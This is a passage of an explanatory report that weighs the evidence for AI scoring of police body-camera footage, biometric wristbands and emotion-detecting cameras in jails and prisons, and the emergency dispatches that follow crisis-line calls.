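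None of this tests the microphones, because both dates in the analysis mark camera upgrades. Staff could have run a much better test by putting microphones in the mirror-image unit, leaving its cameras alone and recording fights in both units.

Counting misconduct across the whole unit was still a good choice, because a count of washroom fights alone would have made the programme look successful even if every fight had moved to a closet. However, the wider count may hide a real fall in misconduct, because new cameras can reveal incidents that nobody would have recorded before.

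Prison managers decided not to install the microphones in other units. This was sensible, given that there were 184 alerts without a fight and staff remained sceptical throughout. The pilot let managers test the microphones without paying to install them across the whole prison.

### Warmer light in Eindhoven

In the Eindhoven lighting project, Indre Kalinauskaite's field studies on Stratumseind tested whether changing the lighting helps once someone has decided to do it. They did not test whether the street's dashboard alerts the control room at the right moment.

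The slight improvement she found was in the atmosphere that trained observers reported, and a street can feel more pleasant without having fewer fights. The observers were also standing in the light they were judging, so it may have improved their own mood, or they may have noticed the colour and guessed its purpose.

A stronger test would randomly choose the nights for warmer light and have people elsewhere judge the crowd from black-and-white video, so they couldn't see the light's colour. Police and ambulance records for the same nights could show whether fewer people got hurt. But because serious fights are rare and the test would cover only one street's weekends, it might have to run for years.

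### Feedback on what officers say

In the podcast episode *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, gives a practical reason for police departments to automate the review of body-camera recordings. Reviewing an hour of footage properly takes at least an hour, and a busy sergeant who has to check five videos a week is unlikely to choose a recording of a six-hour standoff.

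Truleo transcribes all the recordings and grades the words. Officers starting a shift can see their grade for the previous day on a dashboard. Explaining a frisk or a citation beforehand counts as highly professional, while insults, threats and profanity lower the grade. The software may help officers learn to speak in ways that make agitation less likely, but it doesn't alert them when someone is becoming agitated.

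Adams, McLean and Alpert tested this in two randomised trials, in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina (*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, 2026). They preregistered both trials, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose the most flattering outcome afterwards. In Aurora, where the police were under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), substandard professionalism fell significantly. In Richland County, which had no such oversight, officers had highly professional interactions more often. They describe the findings as "mixed but positive".

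The usually quoted percentages come from a preliminary 2024 summary, which the Denver Post obtained and described in *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024). The Aurora trial covered 220 officers and 124,443 videos over six months. A control group received no feedback, officers in a self-auditing group could look up their own scores, and those in a supervised group heard about theirs from a supervisor. Unprofessional incidents fell by 48% in the self-auditing group and 67% in the supervised group. The headline figure was a 57% fall. In Richland County, where the trial covered 180 officers, highly professional behaviour rose by 82%.

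These are large changes, but the Aurora figures compare each group with its own earlier rate. The summary did not include the control group's results, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the feedback. If unprofessional incidents also fell by 30% among officers who received no feedback, the supervised group would have ended up 53% below the control group, and the self-auditing group only 26% below it.

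The 57% figure is ambiguous. It is almost exactly the average of 48% and 67%, so it probably describes the two groups that received feedback. If it covered all 220 officers, and the groups were of similar size and started at similar rates, the control group would have had to improve about as much as the others, and the feedback would have had no effect. The published paper reports a significant result, which makes the first reading much more likely.

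A percentage also doesn't show how common the behaviour was. A fall of 57% could mean going from 200 incidents in every thousand videos to 86, or from 20 to about 9. A police chief deciding whether to spend $250,000 a year, as Aurora did, would want to know the actual rates.

Control groups matter a great deal in this market. Adams told Asher that his team had run another randomised trial, on software that drafts police reports. Its maker had promised that it would cut officers' writing time by 82%. Adams had expected it to help, but it saved no time.

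Comparing results with a control group can also hide an effect. The theory behind body cameras is that officers behave better when they believe someone will review the recording. In Aurora the software reviewed all the footage, including the control group's, and the only difference was that the control group received no feedback. If officers in all three groups became more careful because they knew a computer was analysing their words, the comparison between groups would not measure that improvement. Officers who received feedback presumably also worked alongside some who did not, and those colleagues could have picked up their good habits.

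### Who kept the score

The software that gave officers feedback seems also to have measured the results, since people could hardly have coded 124,443 videos by hand and the outcomes match the categories on Truleo's dashboard. If so, the feedback trained officers on the same measures that were used to judge them.

How much that matters depends on what they learned. An officer who begins to explain every search is doing something useful, even if he does it to get a better grade. But an officer could also explain the search contemptuously, and the transcript would look the same. The software doesn't measure tone or force, so it could give a good grade to an encounter that ended with a frightened person on the ground.

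Aurora stopped using Truleo in March 2024, before the trial's results were released. A city spokesman mentioned concerns about how well it worked, including the accuracy of its transcripts. Transcript errors are a serious problem for an officer whose supervisor confronts him with something he never said, but they are less of a threat to the trial. If they affected all the groups equally, they would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller rather than create a false one.

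Art Acevedo, the interim chief who brought in the software, had once been a strategic adviser to Truleo, though he said he had given up his financial interest before joining the Aurora police. He left in January 2024, and the city let the contract lapse two months later. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, blamed the change of chief and wanted Colorado's attorney general to make the department use the software. The preliminary summary did not conclusively show that reviewing all footage improves professionalism, though Tassone called it "absolutely conclusive proof" that it does.

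Heydari and colleagues worry that such software will never reach its full potential while the police keep sole control of the data. In Aurora, for example, the tool appeared to reduce insults and threats, but the city dropped it without publishing detailed reasons, even though the police department was under court supervision. Other departments kept buying it. By September 2024, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), Truleo counted 30 police agencies among its users, including New York's.

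### Why the two agencies may have differed

The feedback mainly reduced bad conduct in Aurora, while in Richland County it mainly increased good conduct. Adams and colleagues attribute this difference to the setting, arguing that a department under a consent decree has strong reasons to get rid of insults and threats, whereas an agency without one can concentrate on going beyond adequate conduct. This explanation is reasonable, but a comparison of two agencies can't confirm it because they also differ in many other ways. For example, Richland County's deputies may have rarely insulted anyone to begin with, which would have left little bad conduct to reduce.

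The effect also depended on how officers received the feedback. Adams told Asher that feedback from supervisors reduced unprofessional language more, while officers who saw their own scores directly improved more at explaining what they were doing. Supervisors probably had more effect on language because most people are less likely to swear if they expect their sergeant to bring it up. A department could use both methods, but officers might then stop treating the dashboard as a private aid to learning.

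Neither the paper's abstract nor the Denver Post's account of the summary mentions any change in use of force or complaints. Those outcomes would matter most to the people officers stop, who can still be searched without justification even if the officer first gives a polite explanation.

### The Arizona trial

*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports on a separate randomised trial in Arizona that did look at force. The Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. In both departments, officers who used it were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant.

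Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled both departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons. These corrections matter because the study examined at least six outcomes (professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations) in two departments, which makes at least 12 comparisons. If the software had no effect and the tests were independent, 12 comparisons would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level.

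It is also a little odd that force fell while the ratings of officers' words barely changed, since Truleo gives officers feedback on their words and none on their use of force. If better speech had reduced force, speech would probably have changed first. Officers may instead have become more careful about everything because they thought somebody was watching, which is the "civilizing effect" in the paper's title. Or the fall may have been chance, because force is so rare that a few incidents can change the result.

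Use of force is still a better outcome measure than a professionalism rating, because Truleo doesn't produce the force figures. Together with the results from Aurora and Richland County, the Arizona trial makes it fairly likely that this kind of feedback changes how some officers talk. The Arizona trial is a reason to study use of force in a larger trial, but it is not yet enough to promise a city that force will fall.

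The trial was supposed to include a third agency, the Arizona Department of Public Safety, according to *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*, the project description from its funder, Arnold Ventures. The published results cover only the two city departments. The plan also included Truleo's scores for members of the public, such as how grateful or noncompliant they were. Those scores would come closest to showing whether the person being spoken to becomes calmer, which is what matters for de-escalation.

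### AI as the judge of a de-escalation course

Software can also be used only to measure results in a trial of something else. In Virginia Beach, officers were randomly assigned to take a de-escalation course immediately or after a year. Human coders then watched hundreds of body-camera clips from before and after the training. *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind such courses, which is that training should improve how officers communicate, and better communication should make force necessary less often. Evaluations of these courses have found mixed effects on force, so the researchers examined whether training improves communication.

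Trained officers were more likely to try to start a personal conversation and less likely to keep repeating commands. They also showed somewhat more empathy, though that difference was only marginally significant.

*Artificial intelligence in police research* then tested whether software would reach the same conclusion. The researchers ran the same footage through TrustStat, which rated each clip for respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport without data on who had taken the course. The table shows how three of those ratings correlated with what the human coders recorded.

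| Human coders recorded | Respect | Calm | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The correlations are in the expected direction but weak. Even the strongest, −0.38, means that repeated commands account for only about 14% of the variation in the respect rating, and empathy accounts for about 5%. Human coders also make mistakes, so the software may not be the source of all the disagreement. The clarity rating, however, rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noted empathy, so a department that rewarded clarity could encourage the habit that the course tries to break.

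TrustStat rated trained officers higher for respect, calm and tone. The study concludes that the software and the coders reached the same conclusion about the course, and both did find that training improved communication. But they did not both confirm any specific change in behaviour, because the coders had not measured respect, calm or tone, and TrustStat detected no significant difference in the three behaviours they had measured.

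Polis Solutions also has a conflict of interest, because it sells both the course and the software. TrustStat had no data on who had been trained, so it could not have scored officers higher just for taking the course. But the company's instructors and programmers are likely to share an idea of what good policing sounds like. If the course teaches phrases that the software scores highly, trained officers will score higher even if the people they meet feel no calmer. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Polis Solutions declined to explain how TrustStat produces its scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such products only as a first pass, to find patterns that deserve a closer look.

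Researchers could avoid the argument about what counts as respectful by measuring force or arrests from video instead of analyzing speech, but the models are not yet reliable enough. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case in four, models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

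Errors on that scale could hide a real benefit from training. Suppose training cuts the share of encounters that end in handcuffs from 10% to 5%, and a model misclassifies a quarter of the clips that end in handcuffs and a quarter of those that don't. The measured share would fall only from 30% to 27.5%, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

### The Dallas comparison

The researchers in the Dallas study of TrustStat originally planned a field experiment in which officers would take a 32-hour course on procedural justice. Procedural justice is the idea that people accept decisions more readily when the police treat them fairly, listen to them and explain what they are doing. The department was short of staff and already provided a good deal of such training, so the researchers dropped the experiment and instead compared the software's ratings with those of human raters. *Multi-Modal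 Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* therefore evaluates the software's ratings but does not test whether using the software improves policing.

Even on that narrower question, the similar medians are weaker evidence than they seem. TrustStat's original scores for the ten videos ran from −0.02 to 0.26, on a different scale from the human ratings. Before comparing the two, the researchers rescaled the software's scores to run from the lowest human rating to the highest. This guaranteed that both sets would cover the same range and made similar medians more likely.

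The statistical test also compared the groups' scores as a whole rather than video by video. Shuffling TrustStat's ten scores among the videos would not have changed its median or the test result, even if the rudest officer had ended up with the best rating. A chart of average scores is more reassuring, because it shows the software's scores close to the human raters' on most of the videos.

The videos were easy because the researchers left out traffic stops, violence, any use of force, heavy accents, poor light, noisy streets and scenes with many people. Some of these exclusions had good reasons, including the welfare of the raters. But an encounter in which an officer needs to calm someone down is quite likely to be noisy, dark or crowded, and de-escalation is meant to prevent the use of force.

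The two videos with the widest disagreement are the most relevant to de-escalation. One showed an intoxicated person lying on a pavement and the other a mental health crisis, and in both the person in distress said little or nothing to the officers. The participation score covers how far the officer lets the other person have a say, using three questions on a seven-point scale for a maximum of 21. For the first video, TrustStat gave the officer 17.2, while community members averaged 11.3 and police supervisors and academics both averaged 11.5.

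The study suggests that the software may be more sensitive than people to signs of involvement, but this is hard to believe when three very different groups of people agreed so closely. A more likely explanation is that TrustStat counts features such as greetings, acknowledgements and the number of questions asked towards participation. An officer who repeatedly questions somebody who cannot answer would therefore score well on participation, and a supervisor who relied on the score would wrongly praise the officer for listening.

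## What prisons and jails report about their own systems

Few prisons have compared a monitored unit with an unmonitored one, as Moose Lake did, so most of the evidence on these systems comes from the people who run or sell them. One unusually frank account comes from the jail in Ashland County, Ohio, where a wristband detected a man's low heart rate. He was withdrawing from alcohol and went to intensive care, according to WYSU's *Why jail officials believe a biometric bracelet could save lives*. The jail's nurse, Cindy Gorcyzca, said that staff would have caught the problem anyway, but that the alarm brought them to him a little sooner.

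An account like this can show that the wristbands worked that day, what they detected and that someone responded. It leaves out anything the system missed, as the log at Moose Lake does, but it also leaves out false alarms, which that log includes.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the alert. Staff in Ashland County typically check on people every hour, so if an emergency starts at a random moment, the next check is 30 minutes away on average. That delay may matter little in a slow withdrawal, but someone who has stopped breathing will probably be dead by then. Staff can also miss an emergency during a check, because someone with a fading pulse may look asleep.

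### Software that infers moods from video

Prison officials in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, make the boldest claims. When the emirate's prison introduced its system, they told Gulf News that the software analyses camera footage of prisoners' faces, hand movements and way of walking, and alerts the operations room if it predicts a fight, a suicide attempt or vandalism. They did not explain how the software makes these predictions from the footage.

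Ali later reported the results in *How 188 inmates in Sharjah jail got help*. The system picked out 188 prisoners by their facial expressions and "unnatural behaviour", and staff watched them for a while before summoning them. One man who looked sad told staff that his father was in hospital and the family could not pay the bill. Another was depressed because he owed his children's school fees. The prison got a charity to help pay in both cases. An official said that the system had helped reduce fights by 20%, and that there had been no suicides or escape attempts.

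Those two men got real help. But prisoners have many reasons to be sad, and if staff had summoned 188 of them at random, some would surely have mentioned a sick parent or an unpaid bill. The prison could easily test the software by interviewing an equal number of prisoners whom the software had not flagged and comparing how many in each group needed help. Ali's article omits the number of flagged prisoners who were fine, the number of distressed prisoners the cameras missed, the size of the prison population and the period covered.

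The other results are hard to interpret without such figures. Chance could easily explain a fall from 50 fights a year to 40, but not a fall from 500 to 400. In a prison that averages one suicide every two years, about 60% of years pass without one.

Less is public about China. WIRED's *This Surveillance System Tracks Inmates Down to Their Heart Rate* mentions that Chinese prisons use "emotion-tracking" technology, but doesn't name a supplier, say how many prisons use it or give any results. The article is evidence of demand for such software but doesn't show how accurate it is.

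*Big Brother Prison* (Schneier, 2006) describes a new Dutch prison where guards monitored cells with emotion-recognition software and prisoners wore wristbands that tracked their movements. Schneier warned that new surveillance technologies are first used on people with limited rights.

In 2019, Singapore's prison service was testing Avatar, software that detects abnormal activity such as fights and alerts staff. Biometric Update's *Singapore prison testing biometrics and video analysis for inmate management* reports that Avatar had detected real fights but also raised false alarms, which were used to improve its training. The service was also exploring ways to detect signs of depression, for example after an emotional family visit.

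The claim about fights is easier to believe than anything from Sharjah, partly because it includes the failures. Video can usually confirm a fight, so the prison should be able to count true and false alerts, but Biometric Update gives no counts. Retraining on false alarms also doesn't correct for fights that Avatar misses. Those can be added to the training data only if staff learn of them some other way, perhaps from an injury. If staff correct only the false alarms, the software may raise fewer alerts and miss more fights.

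A British tool for predicting violence evaluates prisoners' age, past behaviour and gang ties rather than their present state, according to Digital Watch's *Prisons trial AI to forecast conflict and self‑harm risk*.

### Wristbands and contactless sensors in American jails

The best-known wristband in American jails is OverWatch. In June 2026, WYSU reported that about 75 institutions had adopted it, according to its maker, 4Sight Labs.

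Jails in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh use wristbands that alert staff when a reading changes sharply. Lights on the underside of the band shine into the wrist, and a sensor measures how the reflected light changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the skin. The band also tracks breathing, skin temperature and movement. Boise State Public Radio's *Can a biometric bracelet keep people from dying in jail?* (2025) describes how the bands work in Philadelphia, and TribLive's *Lockup lookout* (2026) covers the newer programme in Pittsburgh, run by Allegheny County.

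| Jail | Who wears the band | Who receives the alert | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | New arrivals, for five days (137 people when reporters visited) | Medical staff | Two life-threatening ones | Common, no count |
| Ashland County, Ohio | Three people | Nurses and officers | One that led to intensive care | No figure |
| Pittsburgh | People with serious health risks (13 in the second week) | Staff at a dashboard monitored day and night | No figure | No figure |

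Philadelphia removes the bands after five days because officials consider a medical emergency less likely by then, although people also die later in their stay. Pittsburgh bought 100 devices for a jail that held 1,688 people. Its OverWatch bands use a separate radio frequency instead of Bluetooth, and Allegheny County says this will stop other wireless systems from interfering with alerts.

Other sensors don't touch the body. In March 2026, 4Sight Labs (2026) announced OptiGuard, software that uses the cameras already installed in single-occupancy cells. It checks whether someone is in the cell and whether they are moving, including the slight movements of breathing. If it detects a person but no movement, it alerts staff. Lack of movement is much easier to define than despair or anger, but the warning may come late. Someone who has overdosed can breathe too slowly for some time before they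 stop moving, and a wristband that measures blood oxygen could alert staff during that time.

### Talitrix in Fulton County

The jails of Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, tried a more ambitious system from Talitrix, a local company. Radio sensors in the walls communicate with prisoners' wristbands. According to WIRED, the system locates each wearer every 30 seconds, averages their heart rate over a minute and takes their usual heart rate into account. Staff get an alert if the rate drops or spikes. They can also watch a three-dimensional replay in which generic figures show who stood near whom. According to the company's documents, the devices are not certified as medical products.

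A spokesman for the sheriff said the system could eventually alert staff when two people who might fight come near each other. This would avoid having to infer anger, but most such meetings presumably end without a fight, so most of these alerts would be false too.

The county approved $2.1 million for the main jail in April 2023, after the death of Lashawn Thompson, whose body was found covered in bed bugs in the psychiatric wing. Talitrix's chief executive said the system would have shown when Thompson's heart rate dropped and how often anyone had visited him. Such a record would be useful to investigators, but it would not have given Thompson the visits he needed.

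The sheriff's office had promised 1,000 wristbands by July. In October, WABE's *Fulton County commissioners take back more than $2 million in emergency funding* (2023) reported that 15 were in use at the main jail. According to Axios' *This is a mess* (2023), the sheriff said about 50 more people wore them at the jail in Alpharetta; WSB Radio reported 31. The commissioners took the money back. Talitrix denied that its system was untested and said it had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on research that proved it worked.

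Dorchester's analysis for EPIC puts the amount spent at $7.4 million, but the payments the sheriff's lawyer described to commissioners, excluding a separate deal for electronic monitoring, add up to about $1.2 million. More than a third of that came from a fund for prisoners' welfare.

The sheriff had sought the system partly to address a staff shortage, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric cuffs being introduced to US county jail*. But Talitrix told 11Alive that staffing and conditions at the jail had slowed the installation.

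### How many alerts, and how many false

OverWatch has the largest published numbers. The Nation (2025) reported in February that OverWatch had monitored over 8,000 people. By March 2026, 4Sight Labs was reporting more than 43,000 people and more than one hundred "early interventions", in which staff received alerts about potential safety or welfare concerns. In July, Allegheny County announced totals of more than 50,000 people, 4 million hours of data and 174 "verified life-saving interventions" that the agencies using the product had reported and substantiated.

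An early intervention does not necessarily save a life. An officer who responds to a potential concern may find a man who needs nothing, and even a man who needs a hospital might have survived until the next check, as the nurse in Ohio thought. It is unclear from the two announcements whether the interventions became more serious between March and July or were only described as more serious.

Neither announcement gives the total number of alerts, so nobody can calculate the precision from them, but the hours of data allow a rough estimate. Four million hours for 174 interventions is about one intervention for every 23,000 hours of wear. If each wearer set off one false alarm a week, there would have been about 24,000 false alarms, or roughly 140 for each intervention, and the precision would have been about 0.7%.

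Even so, the bands may be worth having. If a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, 140 of them take less than 12 hours. Even if only one intervention in ten saved a life, false alarms would take about three weeks of one nurse's working time for each life saved. Philadelphia's officials say they don't mind the false alarms, and on these assumptions they are right not to.

The announcements include counts of rescues but not of emergencies the systems missed. In Philadelphia, the nurse who runs the programme tried to set off an alarm for reporters by banging a band against her hand and then against a wall, but nothing happened. The company's chief executive, David Sanders, explained that staff had tested the same band the same way earlier that day, and that when they cleared the alert, the band learned not to respond to that kind of movement.

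If the bands work that way, the explanation is more worrying than a broken sensor, because a nurse who clears a false alarm after someone thrashes in a nightmare could be training the band to ignore a seizure. 4Sight Labs could answer this by publishing which alerts the band can learn to suppress, for how long, and whether it resets for the next wearer. During the same demonstration, another band in the building raised a false alarm because someone had rolled over on it.

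### Whether fewer people died

Philadelphia's jails have averaged 11 deaths a year recently, which would mean about eight by mid-September. In 2025, only two people had died by then. If the usual rate still held, the chance of two or fewer deaths would be less than 2%, so something had probably changed.

The wristbands are only one possible explanation for the difference in deaths. The jails introduced them in April, and by September the jail population had also fallen to a 33-year low, every housing unit had air conditioning and the jails had hired more guards. Officials credit the wristbands with detecting two life-threatening emergencies. Even if both people would otherwise have died, those two cases would account for only about a third of the difference.

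Fulton County shows why such a fall should be read with caution. At least 10 people died in its custody in the first ten months of 2023. Five died in 2025, according to AJC's *Low level offenders still languish in Fulton jail, ACLU finds* (2026). If the commissioners had paid for all 1,000 wristbands instead of withdrawing the money, the sheriff could now say that deaths had halved since the wristbands arrived.

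The county bought 200 OverWatch devices for Albuquerque's jail and began using them in July 2023. City Desk reported that six more people died in the year after the jail adopted the devices, four of them in the detox unit, and that none of the six had been wearing one. The county cancelled the contract in spring 2024. The jail's chief information officer told the Albuquerque Journal that the bands kept losing their Bluetooth connection, which made the data unreliable, and that people often did not want to wear them because they stood out. 4Sight Labs said the jail had an older version that did not work as well.

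Those six deaths count against the programme, even though they would not count against the device's sensitivity, since none of the six people was wearing a band. A jail should therefore report how many of the people who died or nearly died were wearing a working band, as well as how often the bands raised a correct alert.

National figures can't settle the question either. A federal database lists nearly 4,000 deaths in jails between 2019 and 2023, but it is incomplete, and its most common entry for cause of death is "unavailable".

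A randomised trial could provide better evidence, though it would have to be large. If one in 1,000 high-risk arrivals would normally die and the wristbands halved that rate, a trial would need about 94,000 people, half of them with bands, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. OverWatch has already monitored more than half that number, so several counties could run the trial together. People without a band would get the same checks as before.

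### A pulse, a fight or a mood

Medical alerts have the strongest case of any system in this group, although the evidence on deaths is weak. A failing pulse is much easier to confirm than a mood, the person who responds is trained to help, and a delay can be fatal. A fight is also much easier to confirm than a mood, but someone may already be hurt by the time software detects it, and a false alarm brings officers to the cell instead of a nurse.

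Detecting moods could bring help sooner, for example by letting an officer talk to a man in despair days before a suicide attempt. But prison staff can also ask people how they are. The two men in Sharjah explained their troubles when staff spoke to them, so analysing how they walked may not have been necessary.

A good medical sensor can also become a poor detector of behaviour if its alerts go to officers instead of medical staff. James Kilgore, a researcher on electronic monitoring who spent six years in prison, told WIRED that he feared what staff might do if Talitrix wrongly showed a heart rate of 140 beats a minute. A nurse would probably take the pulse again, but an officer might suspect drugs. Dorchester warns that officers could mistake a health crisis for drug use. Cobb County, also in Georgia, uses its wristbands only in the infirmary, which makes that mistake less likely.

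### Whether sensors replace staff

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about these sensors says they should supplement staff. Michele Deitch, who directs a research centre on prisons and jails at the University of Texas, calls them "not a cure for understaffing" in Government Technology's *Atlanta area jails to track inmates with high tech wristbands*. The sheriff's office in Flagler County, Florida, has added OverWatch to its existing cameras, wellness checks and rounds, according to Flagler County Buzz. Even Anderson, a manager at a company that sells a rival system, writes in *World of Wearables* that wearables cannot replace direct observation.

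Harris County, Texas, is considering AI cameras for its jail, partly to reduce staff workload. The jail has faced years of scrutiny over deaths and staff shortages. The county has only asked companies for information and has not decided to buy anything, according to ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026).

Wristbands can add to a jail's hourly checks, but if the checks slip, the jail loses what an officer might notice and a wristband can't measure, such as a torn sheet, a threat from a cellmate or a man asking for a doctor. A fall in the number of checks would also be easy to overlook, because the wristband dashboard would still look reassuring.

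The bands also create work for staff, who have to fit, charge, clean and keep track of them and answer the alerts. If each of Philadelphia's 137 wearers set off one false alarm a week, responding would take nurses about an hour and a half a day. That is manageable in a well-staffed medical unit, but at night in a small jail, answering an alert could take the only officer away from rounds.

Dorchester points out that the jails most eager for this technology are often the ones with the fewest people to respond. Deaths after unanswered wristband alerts are a plausible danger, but she gives no example of one. An ignored alert would at least leave a record, and Anderson notes that an unresolved alert could raise concerns in an investigation after a death. Lawsuits over jail deaths led to more than $292 million in awards in one five-year sample. This gives jails a strong reason to answer alerts,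 but also a reason to clear them quickly from the screen. The time until someone reaches the cell is therefore a better measure of a jail's response than the time until someone clears the alert.

San Diego County's sheriff dropped an early trial of 4Sight's device because it was bulky, had a short battery life and offered limited monitoring, then planned another trial with volunteers in 2025. Government Technology's *San Diego County to Test Biometric Monitors in Jails* reports that a civilian review board had just recommended health-monitoring technology after examining the death of Keith Bach, who had type 1 diabetes. Bach told a nurse during booking that his insulin pump would soon run out, and medical staff then repeatedly failed to give him his scheduled doses. A wristband might have alerted staff once his condition became critical, but they already knew he needed insulin.

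## What happens after a crisis line or chatbot flags someone

Software can move a texter to the front of a crisis line's queue, but a counsellor then decides what to do. A chatbot has no counsellor, so its maker has to decide in advance what should happen after a flag and who, if anyone, should be told.

The best figures on crisis lines come from the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American network of more than 200 local centres that replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. These figures cover callers whom counsellors judged to be in danger, whether or not software was involved.

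### From assessment to active rescue

A 988 counsellor tries to find out whether the caller wants to die, intends to act and is able to do so. The risk counts as imminent if the counsellor believes the person would probably kill or seriously harm themselves unless somebody intervenes. Counsellors can easily disagree about this. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, quotes an earlier complaint that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

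The counsellor next tries to agree a safety plan with the caller, who might give their pills to a neighbour, stay with a friend or accept a follow-up call. If the caller can't or won't do enough to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt, the network's policy requires the counsellor to send emergency services, with the caller's consent if possible. Sending them without consent is a form of what the network calls active rescue.

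In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) had 132 counsellors at eight centres fill in a form after each call in which they considered the caller at imminent risk of suicide, 491 calls in all. Callers agreed to do something to reduce the danger straight away in 44% of the calls, and to get rid of the means in 13%. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's consent in 19% and without it in 25%. In 39%, they thought the danger had fallen far enough to make emergency services unnecessary. That last figure is based on the counsellors' own judgement, and the forms don't cover what happened to the callers afterwards.

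An older study shows why the network wanted a firmer policy. Researchers who monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight the caller had a change of mind. In the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that made the caller safer. In the later sample, counsellors sent help in 77% of attempts in progress. The firmer policy probably contributed to the difference, but so did the method, because the later data came from forms that counsellors filled in, which would leave out any attempt they failed to recognise.

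### How often help comes without consent

Drapeau, who directs research at the organisation that runs 988, compiled the largest set of figures. They cover calls from 2019 to 2023, mostly from before the number changed to 988. The "not found" row is calculated from his totals.

| | Local centres | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 (0.85%) | 10,125 (0.88%) |
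| Sent without consent | 16,402 (0.83%) | 7,281 (0.63%) |
| Sent, but person not found | 5,578 (0.28%) | 2,051 (0.18%) |
| All dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |

A caller picked at random therefore has slightly less than a 1% chance of a visit they did not agree to. The chance is far higher for callers at imminent risk. The number of involuntary dispatches at the local centres was about a quarter of the number of calls that counsellors rated imminent, although centres report the two numbers separately, so some dispatches may belong to other calls. The 1% figure is accurate for someone who wants to talk about a bad week, but it could mislead someone with a plan and the means to carry it out.

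In the table, 43% of dispatches at the local centres were voluntary, 42% were involuntary, and the rest went to people whom responders could not find. At the backup centres, 52% were voluntary. The federal agency that funds 988 told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that most of these interventions have the caller's consent, but these figures hardly support that.

Centres also differ in how often they send emergency services. In 2007, one did so on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. A gap that wide suggests they applied different thresholds, though some centres may also get more desperate callers. Since 988 now generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, people cannot easily choose a centre based on how readily it sends emergency services.

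Even a small percentage of 988 contacts can amount to many involuntary dispatches. The federal auditor GAO counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed to 988 centres between July 2022 and September 2025. If counsellors had answered them all, and texts and chats had led to involuntary dispatches as often as calls, there would have been between 120,000 and 160,000 such dispatches.

### Lives saved and callers deterred

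The argument for rescue is strongest when an attempt is already under way. Someone who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before a counsellor can agree a plan with them, and respecting a refusal of help may then mean letting them die. Drapeau told CBS News that, for this reason, he doubted involuntary interventions could end completely.

Defenders also argue that people who survive a crisis are often glad they did. This is plausible because suicidal feelings can change within hours, so an ambulance may get someone through the worst of them. But for a caller who has not yet done anything, the danger might also have passed without a visit. The 988 figures can't settle this because the categories that centres report don't cover what happened after the dispatch, such as whether the person lived, went to hospital, felt grateful or ever called again.

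They don't include injuries caused by police either. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, it isn't clear how many involuntary rescues brought police and how many brought paramedics. It matters who comes, because a frightened person holding a knife to hurt themselves may look like a threat to an armed officer. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often a welfare check from 988 ends in harm. The funding agency has drawn up plans for states to report how many contacts lead to a police response, which would provide some of the missing information.

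Fear of the police could also lead to deaths by keeping people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement, 40% that they would have to go to hospital and 23% that they could end up in jail. CBS News puts the first two figures at around one in five, perhaps because it counted only people with stronger worries. People with these worries may still call, and the poll does not show how many suicidal people decided against it.

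Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) draws on surveys and interviews with people who had sought help, and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Such testimony can show that unwanted rescues do harm and how, but not how often. It also necessarily leaves out people who died because no one came to help them.

Whether involuntary visits save more lives than they lose depends on numbers that nobody has. In an invented example, 100,000 people call a crisis line and about 800 get an involuntary visit. If one visit in 50 prevents a death, the policy saves 16 lives. But if fear of a visit keeps another 5,000 suicidal people from calling, and a call would have saved one in 300 of them, the policy also leads to about 17 deaths. Small changes to these figures would reverse the result.

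Sending a mobile crisis team, usually made up of mental health workers, instead of police might reduce the harm and keep the benefit. In one state, according to the research institute NRI (2025), the crisis centre resolved 78% of contacts itself and 21% needed a mobile team. The teams resolved 72% of the crises they attended without more intensive services. But in the calls Gould and colleagues studied, counsellors sent a mobile team without consent only five times, and sent police or an ambulance without consent 121 times. An overdose still needs an ambulance, but a mobile team could go instead of a patrol car to many people who have a plan and have not acted on it.

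### Chatbots that meet people in crisis

Facebook faced a version of this problem before chatbot companies did. In 2017, it began using software to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide. Its reviewers could then offer the user support or ask local emergency services to check on them. Friends could see many of those posts, whereas usually no one else reads a user's conversation with a chatbot.

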